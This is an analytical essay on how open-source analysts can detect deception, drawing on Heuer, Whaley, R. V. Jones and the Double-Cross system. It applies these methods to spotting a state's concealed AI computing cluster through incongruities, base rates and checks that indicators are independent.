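Heuer argues that telling analysts to be more alert to deception can make them easier to deceive. Suppose an analyst believes that a state has a small computing cluster. Eight of his ten reports support this belief, but the state planted them. The other two are genuine and suggest a much larger cluster.

A warning about deception makes the analyst trust all ten reports less. He cannot discard them all, and because he doubts them, he relies more on what he already believed about the state to decide which to keep. The two reports of a large cluster look out of place, so he rejects them as the likely deception. His caution leaves him more confident in the deceiver's version than he was before the warning.

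Suspicion may be justified, but even if the analyst applies it equally to every report, it keeps him close to the opinion he held before the evidence arrived. If he starts with a 10% probability that the large cluster exists and receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, he should raise the probability to 50%. If general distrust makes him treat the ratio as 2, he reaches only 18%, and if he trusts nothing, he stays at 10%.

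Heuer acknowledges that an analyst who has never considered deception may notice overlooked evidence once he does. He supports the paradox with psychological reasoning and reports no experiment that tests it on analysts. The paradox applies most clearly to vague suspicion, since a specific suspicion can be checked. For example, an analyst who suspects that the ministry wrote the four reports to hide the size of the site can look into who wrote them without losing trust in the other six.

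### How well the psychology has held up

Heuer took most of his evidence from laboratory research and acknowledged that it was hard to apply to real intelligence work. Later research supports some of his claims better than others. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) retested 13 psychological findings with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was among the strongest effects. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) pooled experiments on corrected misinformation and found that corrections do not entirely remove its influence, although the remaining effect was small on average.

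Heuer's account of why people see malice in their enemies has held up less well. He relied partly on the theory that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. He also described American analysts of the Soviet Union who thought Soviet leaders were responding to constraints while the Chinese were acting according to their nature, and analysts of China who thought the reverse. Bertram Malle (2006) combined 173 published studies of the supposed difference between how people explain their own behaviour and other people's, and found an average effect close to zero. People can still make this mistake, as the Egyptian troop movements suggest, but there is little reason to expect it in general.

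Heuer also reported that biases persist even after people learn about them and try to avoid them. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had more encouraging results with training games that gave people practice and feedback. The games reduced several biases, including anchoring, by roughly a third immediately and by about a quarter at least two months later. Training therefore seems worthwhile, but the tests did not include an opponent trying to exploit the remaining bias.

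### Which remedies help

Heuer ranks better analysis above the most obvious remedy, collecting more information. He claims that extra information generally makes people much more confident without making them more accurate. In a well-known study published in 1965, Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including clinical psychologists, a man's life history in four instalments and asked the same questions about him after each one. Their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while their confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

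In three further studies, Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie found that people's confidence increased more than their accuracy as they received more information (*Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence*, 2008). This supports a weaker version of Heuer's rule, in which accuracy can improve too. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them generally accurate, and underconfident rather than overconfident. But forecasting is a different task from detecting deception, so these results do not show that the analysts would have noticed a false story.

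Heuer makes an exception for highly diagnostic information, meaning evidence that distinguishes one explanation from the others. For the cluster disguised as a smelter, aluminium sales would be highly diagnostic.

Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war. In each case the victims had specific signs of an attack but discounted them because they conflicted with broader assumptions. He recommended giving such tactical indicators more weight. Heuer agrees that people dismiss unexpected evidence too readily, but notes that Ben-Zvi left out cases where people correctly discounted alarming signs, such as the Egyptian troop movements before Sadat's visit. An analyst who always gave priority to tactical indicators would have fewer surprises but more false alarms, and could not know in advance whether a particular warning was real.

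Heuer has more hope for aids to analysis. People are poor at thinking of all possible explanations, and they tend to count evidence as support for their favourite even when it fits several others equally well. He recommends listing the alternatives, working out what one would observe if each were true, and judging every piece of evidence against all of them. He later developed this advice into the analysis of competing hypotheses. He also suggests ways to make analysts question a fixed view, such as competing teams, discussions with people from other disciplines, and a devil's advocate who argues that deception is taking place.

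Heuer proposed a counterdeception staff for questions so complex that no single analyst could make the strongest case both for and against deception. His example was whether the Soviet Union had misled the United States about its strategic missiles. The staff would make sure that someone worked out the full case for deception. Heuer warned that it should not become an analytical elite or a permanent devil's advocate. Colleagues soon learn to ignore someone whose job is always to disagree, and a staff whose only task is to find deception has an incentive to find it.

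The CIA created a small unit of this kind in 1982 and broke it up before the end of the decade. Such units have trouble keeping allies because each deception they uncover usually exposes an earlier mistake by another analyst. A small open-source team could probably get much of the benefit by giving one member a few days to build the case for deception and rotating the task among members. That person should be free to report that the case is weak.

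### Write the expectation down

Before looking at new evidence, an analyst can apply Heuer's advice by writing down what he expects of the actor, who would benefit if he kept believing it, and what he should be able to see if it were false. A dated record also makes it harder to believe later that he had expected the new evidence all along.

A common assumption is that a country's laboratories publish their best AI work. It matters because analysts often judge a programme by its papers and released models. An analyst might write this expectation in a usable form as "There is an 80% probability that the best model this country has released is no more than six months behind the best it has." The analyst should add reasons, perhaps that the country's laboratories have released strong models before and that its researchers want recognition.

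A state with a secret programme would benefit if this belief persisted. So would companies that want regulators to think export controls are working, and officials abroad who want credit for those controls. The analyst benefits too, because papers take little effort to read and the belief lets him rely on them. None of this is evidence of deception, since almost every belief is useful to somebody, but the analyst should not use statements from those who benefit to support the belief.

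He then lists what he might see if it were false. The entries below are illustrative.

| Possible sign of unpublished advances | Could an outsider see it? | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers stay in their jobs but stop publishing | Usually, because papers name their authors | They became managers or moved to product work |
| Papers on a method dwindle while job advertisements for it continue | Often | The company is protecting a trade secret |
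| The laboratory buys far more chips than its published models appear to need | Sometimes, if sales records are good | It uses the chips to serve customers |
| AI in government or company use performs better than any released model | Rarely, if use stays internal | Engineers built better tools around a released model |

The first two signs have a precedent from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission and that the field's leading scientists had stopped publishing. He wrote to Stalin that the silence probably meant a secret bomb programme, and he was right. Gaps in AI publishing are harder to interpret because companies routinely keep valuable methods from competitors. The assumption that a country publishes its best work could easily be false without any state deception. The analyst should therefore assess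 separately whether laboratories hold back their best work and whether the government is hiding it.

He should also decide in advance how much each sign would change his estimate. He might lower it from 80% to 60% if several leading researchers disappeared from the literature, and to 40% if chip purchases also far exceeded the needs of the published models. If he finds neither sign, he can become somewhat more confident, but only to the extent that he would have noticed them if they were there.

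A state that anticipates this list can tell its researchers to keep publishing minor papers. That would take some of their working time but keep their names in the journals. However, a run of minor papers from people who used to write major ones would be odd, and an analyst who compared the new papers with their earlier work might notice.

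## Look for what does not fit: incongruity detection

Comparing scientists' new papers with their earlier ones is a small example of Whaley's general method for detecting deception, which is to look for incongruities. An incongruity is a feature that is present, missing or altered in a way that does not fit how the owner presents the thing. Whaley argued that every deception contains at least one, because a fake with every feature of the real thing would be the real thing.

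Other professions use the same method under other names. In the introduction to his bibliography *Detecting Deception* (2006), Whaley mentions magicians, who look for discrepancies, and scientists, who look for anomalies. The biologist T. H. Huxley called it the method of Zadig, after a Voltaire character who described a horse he had never seen from the traces it had left. All of them reason back from an observation to its most probable cause.

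### Whaley's rules

Whaley developed his rules for detection partly with Jeffrey Busby, a magician. Under their congruity-incongruity rule, a genuine thing is consistent with all its own characteristics, while a false thing clashes with at least one characteristic of whatever it imitates. The plus-or-minus rule states that a fake is missing something the real thing has or includes something extra, and finding either difference is enough to expose it.

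The British identified one disguised German device because it was far more sensitive than its apparent purpose required. In 1940 German bombers carried a receiver that was apparently for landing in poor visibility. Its real purpose was to pick up Knickebein, a system of radio beams that guided bombers to British targets at night. Jones worked this out, and on the night of 21 June 1940 a search aircraft found the beams on the frequencies he expected. He describes the investigation in a lecture printed as the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence* (1947).

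In *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception*, Porter (2016) quotes Whaley's later, stronger claim that anyone who creates a deception also creates all the clues needed to detect it. On this view there are always at least two incongruities, one in what the deceiver hides and one in what he shows instead. An analyst can start with either. For the cluster disguised as an aluminium smelter, the hidden side might be a large consignment of AI chips that entered the country but never turned up in any known data centre, and the visible side might be a smelter that no metal trader has ever bought from.

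Whaley and Busby also proposed what they called the ombudsman method. Their work identifies ways of collecting data that are likely to reveal anomalies, according to *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004). This is useful because an analyst who reads only what reaches him mostly sees the features the deceiver chose to show, so he has to search for the others.

### Comparing a site with the genuine article

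Analysts can apply these rules by describing the genuine item in detail, listing the features it must have, comparing the suspect item with that list, and investigating each discrepancy until they can explain it.

A smelter makes aluminium by running an electric current through alumina, a white powder, dissolved in a molten bath. Each tonne of metal takes roughly two tonnes of alumina and 14 megawatt-hours of electricity. A plant that draws 100 megawatts all year should therefore take in about 125,000 tonnes of alumina, or fourteen 25-tonne lorryloads a day, and send out about 63,000 tonnes of aluminium. The same power would run about 100,000 H100 chips, which would arrive in a few deliveries and stay on site.

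| Feature of a working smelter | What a disguised cluster might show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alumina arrives every week | Little or none arrives | The plant is still testing its equipment |
| Aluminium leaves for known buyers | Nobody in the trade has bought any | A state company uses all of it |
| Equipment removes fluoride from the fumes | The equipment is missing or idle | The owner ignores pollution rules |
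| Heat escapes through vents along the roof | Chillers stand beside the halls | A casting shop needs cooling water |

The first three discrepancies are missing features that a smelter needs, and the fourth, the chillers, is an extra feature that a smelter has little use for. This makes them more informative than a high fence or an unfriendly guard, which many legitimate factories have.

The analyst should write down this list, like his expectations, before he studies the site. Otherwise, if something there looks strange to him, he may decide that a genuine smelter would not have it.

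The procedure depends on knowing what the real thing should look like, and experts can get this wrong. In 1943 British aircraft photographed what was clearly a large rocket at Peenemünde, a German experimental station on the Baltic. Some British experts thought a rocket that large was unworkable, so they argued that it was a hoax to distract from something more important. Rocket experts had estimated that it weighed 80 tons with a 10-ton warhead. Jones's group estimated 12 tons with a 1-ton warhead, which proved correct.

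Jones tested the hoax theory by working out what else would have to be true. A successful hoax would lead the British to bomb Peenemünde, so the Germans would presumably attempt one only if the station did not matter. But Jones had a circular about petrol coupons that a clerk in the German Air Ministry had sent to the experimental stations. Its address list, apparently in order of importance, placed Peenemünde above some stations that Jones knew were important. The clerk could hardly have expected the British to read the circular. Bomber Command attacked Peenemünde that August.

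An open-source analyst can look for similar routine documents, such as a tender for snow clearance or a canteen contract. As in Jones's case, they may show that a suspicious site is what it appears to be.

Data centre designs change within a few years, so the analyst's description of a genuine cluster can easily be out of date. If he expects rows of cooling fans on the roof, he may miss a cluster that sends its heat into a city's heating network.

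### Jones's tests for a spoof

Stech and Elsässer summarise Jones's advice on distinguishing a deliberate fake, or spoof, from something merely odd. The analyst should use several channels, examine an anomaly at finer and coarser resolution, compare the spread and skew of data as well as the average, and create situations in which the other side must reveal more.

Finer resolution can expose details that a deceiver did not bother to get right, as well as things that are simply small. Jones's staff guessed that the Germans would put a small new type of radar next to larger sets that the British had already located, so they searched every photograph of the larger sets for likely specks. They found one near Bruneval, on the French coast, and had to examine several photographs to make sure it was not dust. For an open-source analyst, finer resolution might mean reading individual shipping records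 instead of annual totals, or buying a sharper image of one corner of a site.

At a coarser level, he checks whether the details add up. If a country's smelters report making 500,000 tonnes of aluminium, the country must have obtained about a million tonnes of alumina. A fake 100-megawatt smelter that reported normal production would leave the national accounts short by about 125,000 tonnes of alumina, an eighth of the total, which would be hard to overlook. In China, which makes over 40 million tonnes of aluminium a year, the same shortfall would be hard to distinguish from ordinary statistical errors.

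Spread and skew are useful because a forger may get the average right and the variation wrong. Suppose a real smelter makes 5,200 tonnes in each of ten months, close to its capacity, and 4,000 tonnes in each of two months when equipment breaks down. A forger who knows only the monthly average of 5,000 tonnes might report 4,900 tonnes for six months and 5,100 for the other six.

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 450 tonnes for the real plant and 100 for the forgery. The real figures are also lopsided, since a plant can fall far below its capacity but cannot rise far above it. Skewness measures this:

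skewness = average of (x − mean)³ / (standard deviation)³

The skew is about −1.8 for the real plant and 0 for the forgery. A more careful forger would scale another smelter's figures, which would reproduce both the spread and the skew. An analyst could still detect the forgery by recognising the other smelter's breakdowns or by checking whether the plant's power use fell in the same months.

Jones's experiments could be dangerous. In late 1942 the British wanted to confirm details of the radar in German night-fighters, so the crew of a search aircraft acted as a target and listened for the signal. A night-fighter attacked them eleven times and wounded nearly all of them. On the way home they dropped their most badly wounded man over Canterbury by parachute with the log of observations, in case they crashed on landing.

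Open-source analysts have safer options, such as filing freedom-of-information requests, asking questions at a planning hearing, or asking the plant's press office how much metal it sold last year. They should use their own names, to stay within the law and because an exposed false identity would damage their credibility. An evasive answer proves little, since companies often refuse to discuss sales. A specific answer is more useful because the analyst can check it.

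An event such as a power cut can help analysts test whether a supposed smelter is really a data centre. The molten bath in a smelter starts to solidify after several hours without power, and restarting the plant can take months, whereas a data centre can be running again the next day. If the region loses power for a night and the site is back at full load by the following afternoon, the analyst has strong evidence that it is not a smelter.

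These tests can also help the deceiver, who learns from an awkward question which part of his story to fix. If the analyst asks about alumina and lorries begin arriving a month later, the timing is suspicious, but the analyst can no longer use the absence of lorries to find the next disguised site.

### The numbered rocket sites

Jones also learned about the V-2, the rocket under development at Peenemünde, from the arrangements for hiding it. A captured German map showed decoy sites numbered 15 to 20. He inferred that there were 14 more sites not shown on the map, and estimated a rate of 800 rockets a month. The Germans had intended 900, so his estimate was about 11% too low, although he claimed in the lecture that none of his group's technical or logistic estimates for the rocket was more than 10% out.

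The decoys could mislead only someone looking at the ground. A map that the Germans had made for their own use accurately showed the decoys as part of the plan, and the people running the plan needed consistent numbers to avoid confusion.

Allied statisticians used serial numbers from German tanks in a similar way. If someone draws k numbers at random from a series that starts at 1, and the highest is m, a good estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. Four tanks with a highest number of 60 would suggest a total of 74. The formula does not suit Jones's map, because six consecutive numbers from one area are not a random draw. They imply only that there were at least 20 sites, assuming the Germans began at 1 and left no gaps.

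Contract numbers, building permits and names such as "Hall 7" can suggest how large a data centre programme is, but they are easy to falsify. When the US Navy created its third SEAL team in 1980, it named it SEAL Team Six, reportedly to make the Soviet Union think there were more teams. An analyst who finds a Hall 7 should look for evidence of the other six halls before counting them.

### Clues that nobody can see

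Whaley's central argument is nearly true by definition, because a fake must differ from the real thing in some way. But the difference may be somewhere an analyst can't observe, such as inside a locked building. Auditors have this problem too, even though they can demand a company's books and see much more than an open-source analyst. *Real Examples of Why Financial Statement Audits Cannot Detect All Fraud* (2016), which draws on an expert witness's experience of major fraud cases, discusses factors that can make a fraud nearly impossible to discover even when auditors work competently.

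A deception is easier to detect the more incongruities it contains. Suppose an analyst has a 5% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. If there are n of them, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. With two, the minimum according to Whaley, this is about 10%. With fifty, it is 92%. Large deceptions that last for years should therefore be easier to detect, although a deceiver who knows what the analyst can see will concentrate on removing those clues.

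Porter, who worked for the CIA and then for the cybersecurity company FireEye, doubts that Whaley's rule works at all for computer attacks. Making a digital decoy takes a few keystrokes, without the expense and physical space that an inflatable aircraft requires. Intruders can delete the logs that record what they did, work from a previous victim's machine, and plant evidence that incriminates someone else. Porter also argues that investigators of such attacks have only interpretations of what a program did, never raw evidence of the kind a detective finds at a crime scene.

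He exaggerates this last difference, since a detective also has to interpret a bloodstain. His own remedy is to look for a different kind of incongruity by asking how many people an operation would need, who paid them, and where the supposed attackers learned their skills. The hackers he calls APT29 broke into Western government networks with emails that could pass for ordinary criminal spam. But they chose their targets carefully and recovered quickly when defenders removed them, which suggested a large organisation. Other evidence pointed to Moscow. If a group of amateurs works full time with no visible source of income, the income is a missing feature in the sense of the plus-or-minus rule.

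Porter's criticism applies to much of the public record on AI. A state can produce a company website, staff profiles or a press release about aluminium exports much more cheaply than it can produce 63,000 tonnes of aluminium. Consistency among such documents is therefore weak evidence that the company is genuine.

### Odd but honest

Real organisations often have features that look wrong by accident. If an analyst checks genuine smelters for 20 features, and each feature has a 5% chance of looking wrong by accident, 64% of the smelters will have at least one apparent incongruity. Using a list of necessary features helps because they are less likely to look wrong by accident.

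Even a large, obvious oddity can be innocent. In November 1939 the British received an anonymous report from Oslo that described German radar, large rockets and the experimental station at Peenemünde. Many argued that it must be a plant, because no one man could know so much. The author was Hans Ferdinand Mayer, who headed a research laboratory at Siemens, and most of what he wrote was correct. Jones decided to trust the report, and it later helped him work out another German bombing system months before the Germans relied on it.

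Accidents and deception can look the same in a single observation. Stech and Elsässer give the example of a satellite image that shows nothing, perhaps because of fog or because someone has made smoke. They suggest looking for consistency over time and across different kinds of evidence, since unrelated faults are unlikely to support the same story. A customs office that loses records for every sort of factory is probably just badly run, but deception becomes more likely if, over two years, it loses only the records that would reveal the size of one site.

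A real incongruity can also lead to the wrong conclusion about what the deceiver is hiding. Saddam Hussein's behaviour before the 2003 invasion of Iraq suggested that he was concealing the truth about his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Deception Recognition* (McPherson, 2010) recounts that Saddam later told his interrogator that UN inspectors had destroyed most of the weapons and Iraq had dismantled the rest. He had kept this secret to deter Iran from attacking.

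False alarms are a serious problem when deception is rare. Suppose that 2% of sites conceal something, and that a check flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 sites, 200 conceal something, and the check flags 180 of them. It also flags 980 of the other 9,800. Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged sites, or about 16%, conceal something.

A second check that is just as accurate, and whose errors are independent of the first, would flag 162 of the 180 real cases and 98 of the 980 honest sites that the first check flagged. About 62% of the sites flagged by both checks (162 of 260) would then be real cases. But requiring both checks to flag a site would miss 38 of the 200 concealed sites, compared with 20 for the first check alone. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, for instance because both rely on the same faulty records, only about 25% of the sites flagged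 by both would be real cases.

With a single check, at least half of the flagged sites will be real only if the false-alarm rate is no higher than d × b / (1 − b), where b is the base rate and d is the share of real cases that the check detects. Here that limit is 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 1.8%, so the analyst would have to cut false alarms substantially. *Detecting Infrequent Deception*, which derives equations for lie-detector screening, similarly finds that detecting rare liars requires far more accuracy than even the most enthusiastic supporters of lie detectors have claimed.

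A single strong incongruity can be better evidence than two mediocre ones. Suppose 90% of disguised smelters receive no alumina for a year, compared with one in a thousand genuine ones (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 900, so a year without deliveries raises the probability of a disguise from 2% to about 95%. The analyst would first have to confirm that he could have seen any deliveries.

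How much the false alarms matter depends on what he does next. Reducing 10,000 sites to 1,160 while keeping nine tenths of the real cases is very useful if the next step is to buy another satellite image, but publishing the names of all 1,160 would be reckless. Jones compared scientific intelligence to a watchdog that must not bark at false alarms, because its owner will stop listening. In 1943 another British section correctly recognised the signs of a German rocket but raised the alarm before anyone knew enough to act on it. Jones thought it should have looked for more facts first.

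### How auditors catch rare frauds

Auditors also look for a kind of deception that most of them rarely encounter. In *Detecting Deception: Adversarial Problem Solving in a Low Base-Rate World* (Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues, 2001), 24 partners from international accounting firms each reviewed four cases about real companies, without being told that all four had committed financial fraud. Many failed to detect it, but a few succeeded consistently.

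Johnson and colleagues explain the difference by how the auditors interpreted the inconsistencies they found. The successful auditors considered what the managers wanted and what the managers could have done to get it. This is a version of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, predicting someone's behaviour from their beliefs and goals. The researchers attribute the failures to errors in the accounting knowledge needed to apply this approach to a particular set of accounts.

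The researchers then built a computer model that used the same approach, and it detected the frauds in all four cases. When they gave it each auditor's errors, the resulting models accounted for 84 of the 96 judgements (24 auditors times four cases). This second result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers took the errors from the same judgements that the models then had to reproduce. All four companies were fraudulent, so an auditor who suspected every company would have had a perfect score, and the study cannot show how often the successful auditors would have accused an honest one.

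A later experiment gives the explanation some independent support. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a University of Georgia thesis, found that auditors who had to connect warning signs with the managers' goals identified more of the relevant fraud risks than auditors who did not.

Stech and Elsässer use the auditor study to describe where analysts go wrong. Some never notice the anomaly, or dismiss it as irrelevant. Some blame it on a gap in the data or a processing error. Others do not think of deception, or never ask what the deceiver would gain by it. For the smelter without alumina, an analyst could ask what its owner gains from a false factory. One answer is tax fraud, which in many countries is probably a more common reason than a secret AI programme.

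### Who has the advantage

Jones and Whaley thought the detective has the advantage, because a deceiver has to get everything right while the detective needs to find only one mistake. *Cyber Counterdeception* contrasts their view with that of the strategy scholar Michael Handel, who wrote of "the persistent difficulty involved in attempting to expose deception". Porter's examples fit well with Scot Macdonald's view that new technology keeps deceivers ahead.

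Whaley studied 143 types of professional detective and found that the consistently successful ones were curious, well prepared and intuitive, and reasoned backwards from effects to causes. But a study of successful detectives cannot show how often other people fail with the same method. He also estimated that the police and military intelligence analysts solve 90 to 95% of their mysteries by routine work, but admitted that the rest tend to include the most important surprises, such as Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. McPherson notes that past research and practice offer much less guidance on detecting deception than on carrying it out.

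The argument that one mistake is enough to expose a deception also ignores false alarms. The detective has to distinguish the deceiver's mistake from accidental oddities, and at a base rate of 2%, a typical oddity will not persuade anyone. The deceiver also only has to satisfy the people who are looking.

Jones and Whaley are more likely to be right about a large physical site that has to look like something else for years, because the cheapest disguises lack features that the analyst can name in advance. The deceiver can respond by making the disguise partly real, for example by running a small working smelter at one end of the site, with real alumina, fumes and customers. An analyst who only checks whether lorries come and go would find nothing wrong, but one who compares metal output with electricity use might still notice that the plant seems to need four times as much electricity per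 tonne as any other smelter.

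## Check whether agreeing indicators are independent

Comparing records of a smelter's metal output and electricity use helps an analyst only if nobody could have adjusted both. If the ministry that publishes the production figures also owns the power company, it can make the two records agree. With more indicators, too, the analyst should find out how many separate origins they have before counting how many agree.

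### Jones's Lemma

*Deception Maxims* uses the name Jones's Lemma for two observations by R. V. Jones. Deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information. But, within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe him.

In a 1957 lecture on the theory of practical joking, Jones pointed out that telephone hoaxes are easy because the hoaxer only has to imitate a voice. His wartime example was the foil-covered paper strips that British bombers dropped by the million when they attacked Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. The strips were about 27 centimetres long, half the wavelength of the radar that directed German guns and fighters, so they gave strong echoes and filled the screens with false aircraft. The British lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5%, compared with roughly 6% on earlier raids on the city.

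The strips worked only against radar on about that wavelength. The Germans soon introduced a night-fighter radar with a wavelength of more than three metres, which the short strips hardly affected. The new radar stayed useful until July 1944, when the British captured a set and cut longer strips. German engineers also modified their older radar to measure speed, so that operators could distinguish bombers from strips drifting with the wind.

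In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at the CIA, Jones recommended both kinds of response, because a false signal has to imitate more when the channel is more sophisticated. He expected the opponent to block some channels and send false signals, preferably consistent ones, through as many of the others as possible.

Indicators from different instruments are not necessarily independent. *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) describes equipment that alters an aircraft's signature in several parts of the spectrum at once. An enemy with an array of sensors might then mistake a bomber for an unarmed cargo plane.

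Heuer is also less hopeful than Jones about extra channels. He thinks leaks and uncontrolled channels seldom ruin a deception that fits the target's beliefs. The two views are compatible, because an extra channel makes the deceiver's work harder only if the target takes that channel seriously.

### The German agents in Britain

During the Second World War, German intelligence believed it had a productive network of agents in Britain, but they worked for MI5, the British security service. Andrew's *MI5 in World War II* puts the number of German agents whom MI5 turned at 120. The best of them, a Catalan businessman code-named Garbo, told the Germans that he had 28 sub-agents, all invented by him and his MI5 case officer. A German officer who compared the reports of Garbo and his sub-agents was therefore comparing reports that came from a single source.

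Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, writes that the committee he chaired kept the agents from contradicting one another on facts the Germans could easily check. It also made sure that their reports did not look too much alike.

Masterman lists six German sources of information about Britain: aerial photographs, intercepted radio, prisoners, pre-war knowledge that the Germans updated from the press, neutral embassies, and agents. MI5 controlled only the agents, which limited what the agents could say. In early 1943 the British considered inventing seven to ten army divisions. Masterman's committee thought the Germans would not believe in them without matching radio traffic, and the army could not spare the people to transmit it. The scheme made little progress until the following winter, when radio operators became available.

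By the time of the Normandy landings, the British were using false radio traffic, dummy landing craft and real troop movements to support the agents' story that the main attack would come at Calais. On 9 June 1944, three days after the landings, Garbo reported that there had been 75 divisions in Britain, when the real number was about 50.

The Germans checked the agents' reports by questioning prisoners in Normandy. The agents had described the prisoners' units correctly, so the Germans also trusted what they said about the units still in England. But only real units could land in France and have men captured, so the prisoners could never have exposed the invented divisions.

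Other evidence might have exposed the agents. When German flying bombs began to hit London in June 1944, the agents exaggerated how many fell in the north and west, so that the Germans would shorten the bombs' range. But London's evening papers printed maps of where the bombs had fallen, which Masterman considered a great danger to the deception. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios* asks why the British let Garbo transmit so much, since they should have been able to locate a real spy who was on the air that often. The Germans hunted illegal radios themselves and could have wondered about this too.

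When V-2 rockets followed the flying bombs, the agents reported real impact sites in central London but paired them with the times at which other rockets had fallen five to eight miles short. The place and the time would each have passed a separate check, so only someone who checked them together would have found the lie. Over four weeks in early 1945, the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week.

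A source can be independent of the deceiver and still be wrong. A German in Spain or Portugal, called Ostro by the British, sent Berlin reports from imaginary agents in England. MI5 had no control over him, so it plotted his false reports of bomb damage on a map and adjusted its own agents' reports until the average of all the reports fell where it wanted.

For much of the war, MI5 was afraid to assume that it controlled every German agent in Britain. It took precautions with each message in case an undiscovered spy contradicted it. There were no such spies, and Masterman later regretted the opportunities that this caution had wasted. An open-source analyst can create the same uncertainty for a deceiver by keeping some sources secret, although this makes the analyst's conclusions harder to check.

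### Five indicators and one deceiver

The cost of ignoring a common deceiver is easy to calculate. Suppose that an analyst looks for five indicators of some AI capability. Each appears with probability 0.8 if the capability exists and 0.2 if it does not (these figures, like the others in this example, are invented). He finds all five. If they are independent, he can multiply their likelihood ratios:

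0.8⁵ / 0.2⁵ = 0.32768 / 0.00032 = 1,024

Now suppose that when the capability is absent, there is a 10% chance that one deceiver fakes all five indicators. In the other 90% of cases, each indicator still appears by accident with probability 0.2.

P(all five | no capability) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ = 0.1003

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.32768 / 0.1003, or about 3.3. A single indicator under the same threat would give 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 2.9, so the other four add little.

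If one of the five is beyond the deceiver's control, he can fake the other four but has to rely on luck for that one:

P(all five | no capability) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ = 0.0203

The ratio rises to about 16. The table shows how this changes the estimate of an analyst who began with a 10% probability that the capability exists.

| What the analyst finds | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
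|---|---|---|
| One indicator, which a deceiver may have faked | 2.9 | 24% |
| Five indicators, all of which a deceiver may have faked | 3.3 | 27% |
| Five, with one beyond his control | 16 | 64% |
| Five, with two beyond his control | 76 | 89% |
| Five, with no deceiver | 1,024 | 99% |

The indicator that the deceiver cannot control is just as useful when it is absent. If the analyst finds only the other four, the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, and he should return to his original estimate of 10%.

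The same calculation applies to a state that hides a capability. If there is a 10% chance that the state would suppress all five indicators, failing to find any of them favours the innocent explanation by a factor of 3.3 instead of 1,024.

An innocent common cause can make indicators agree, just as a deceiver can. A company that builds an ordinary cloud-computing centre will order transformers, install cooling, advertise for engineers and import servers, even if it never trains an advanced AI model. An analyst who treats these as four independent signs of a training cluster will be far too confident that he has found one.

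### Trace each indicator to its origin

The analyst should first trace each indicator back to the person or instrument that recorded it. If a newspaper took a figure from a consultancy, which took it from a supplier's presentation, the analyst should list the presentation as the origin. An analyst who cannot find an origin should not count the item as independent.

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips. A few days later the research firm SemiAnalysis published an estimate of about 50,000 chips of several related types. The firm's founder had posted a similar figure in November 2024. Wang may have had his own information, or he may have been repeating that post. An analyst who can't find out which is true should count the two statements as one indicator.

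He then merges the indicators that share an origin. Intelligence agencies use the term "circular reporting" for a claim that passes between organisations and returns looking like confirmation. Repeated reports from one informant can also look like confirmation. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies received almost a hundred reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, through German intelligence. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that he had supplied virtually all of the agencies' information on the subject, and that he was a fabricator.

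Shared mistakes are good evidence of a common origin. If two reports give the same wrong postcode for a data centre, one author probably copied the other or both used the same document.

Agreement between independent sources can be very strong evidence. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, discusses two witnesses who tell the same unusual story, which is unlikely if they are lying independently. If each liar picks independently from the same hundred equally plausible stories, their stories will match only 1% of the time, but if they have talked beforehand, they can match every time. The value of the agreement therefore depends almost entirely on whether the witnesses could have coordinated.

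For each remaining origin, the analyst records who could alter it, what resources that would take, and how many people would have to know. Language models now make it easy to produce matching documents for many channels. Falsifying both sides of a customs record takes help in two countries, and faking a heat signature means using real energy month after month. Few channels are completely beyond a state's reach, so the analyst compares how hard each would be to falsify.

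The analyst should also check the independence of items he seems to have found by accident. Wirtz observes that planted information is often more convincing when it appears incidental to a visit or an academic exchange. For example, a visiting researcher who glimpses a wall chart in a laboratory may be an independent witness, but her hosts chose her route and may have meant her to see the chart.

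### Compare quantities that must agree

Some quantities have to agree for physical reasons. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, which has to leave the building, and the racks take up floor space. The figures below assume that each H100 chip uses about one kilowatt, including its share of networking and cooling, and that each rack holds 32 chips and occupies three square metres, including its share of the aisles.

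| Quantity | For 20,000 chips | For 100,000 chips | Innocent reason for finding more than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 20 megawatts | 100 megawatts | A factory next door uses the same connection |
| Water, if evaporation removes all the heat | 700 tonnes a day | 3,600 tonnes a day | The pipes leak, or other buildings share them |
| Floor space | 1,900 square metres | 9,400 square metres | The operator left room to expand |
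| Chips bought | 20,000 | 100,000 | The buyer resells some of them |

Suppose a company declares 20,000 chips at a site that draws 100 megawatts, but those chips account for only a fifth of the power. To conceal another 80,000, the company would have to explain or falsify the electricity, the cooling and the purchases, and the false figures would have to match one another. This is harder when a power company, a water company and a foreign supplier each keep their own records. If one government owns all three, the analyst needs a measurement that the government does not supply, such as a thermal satellite image.

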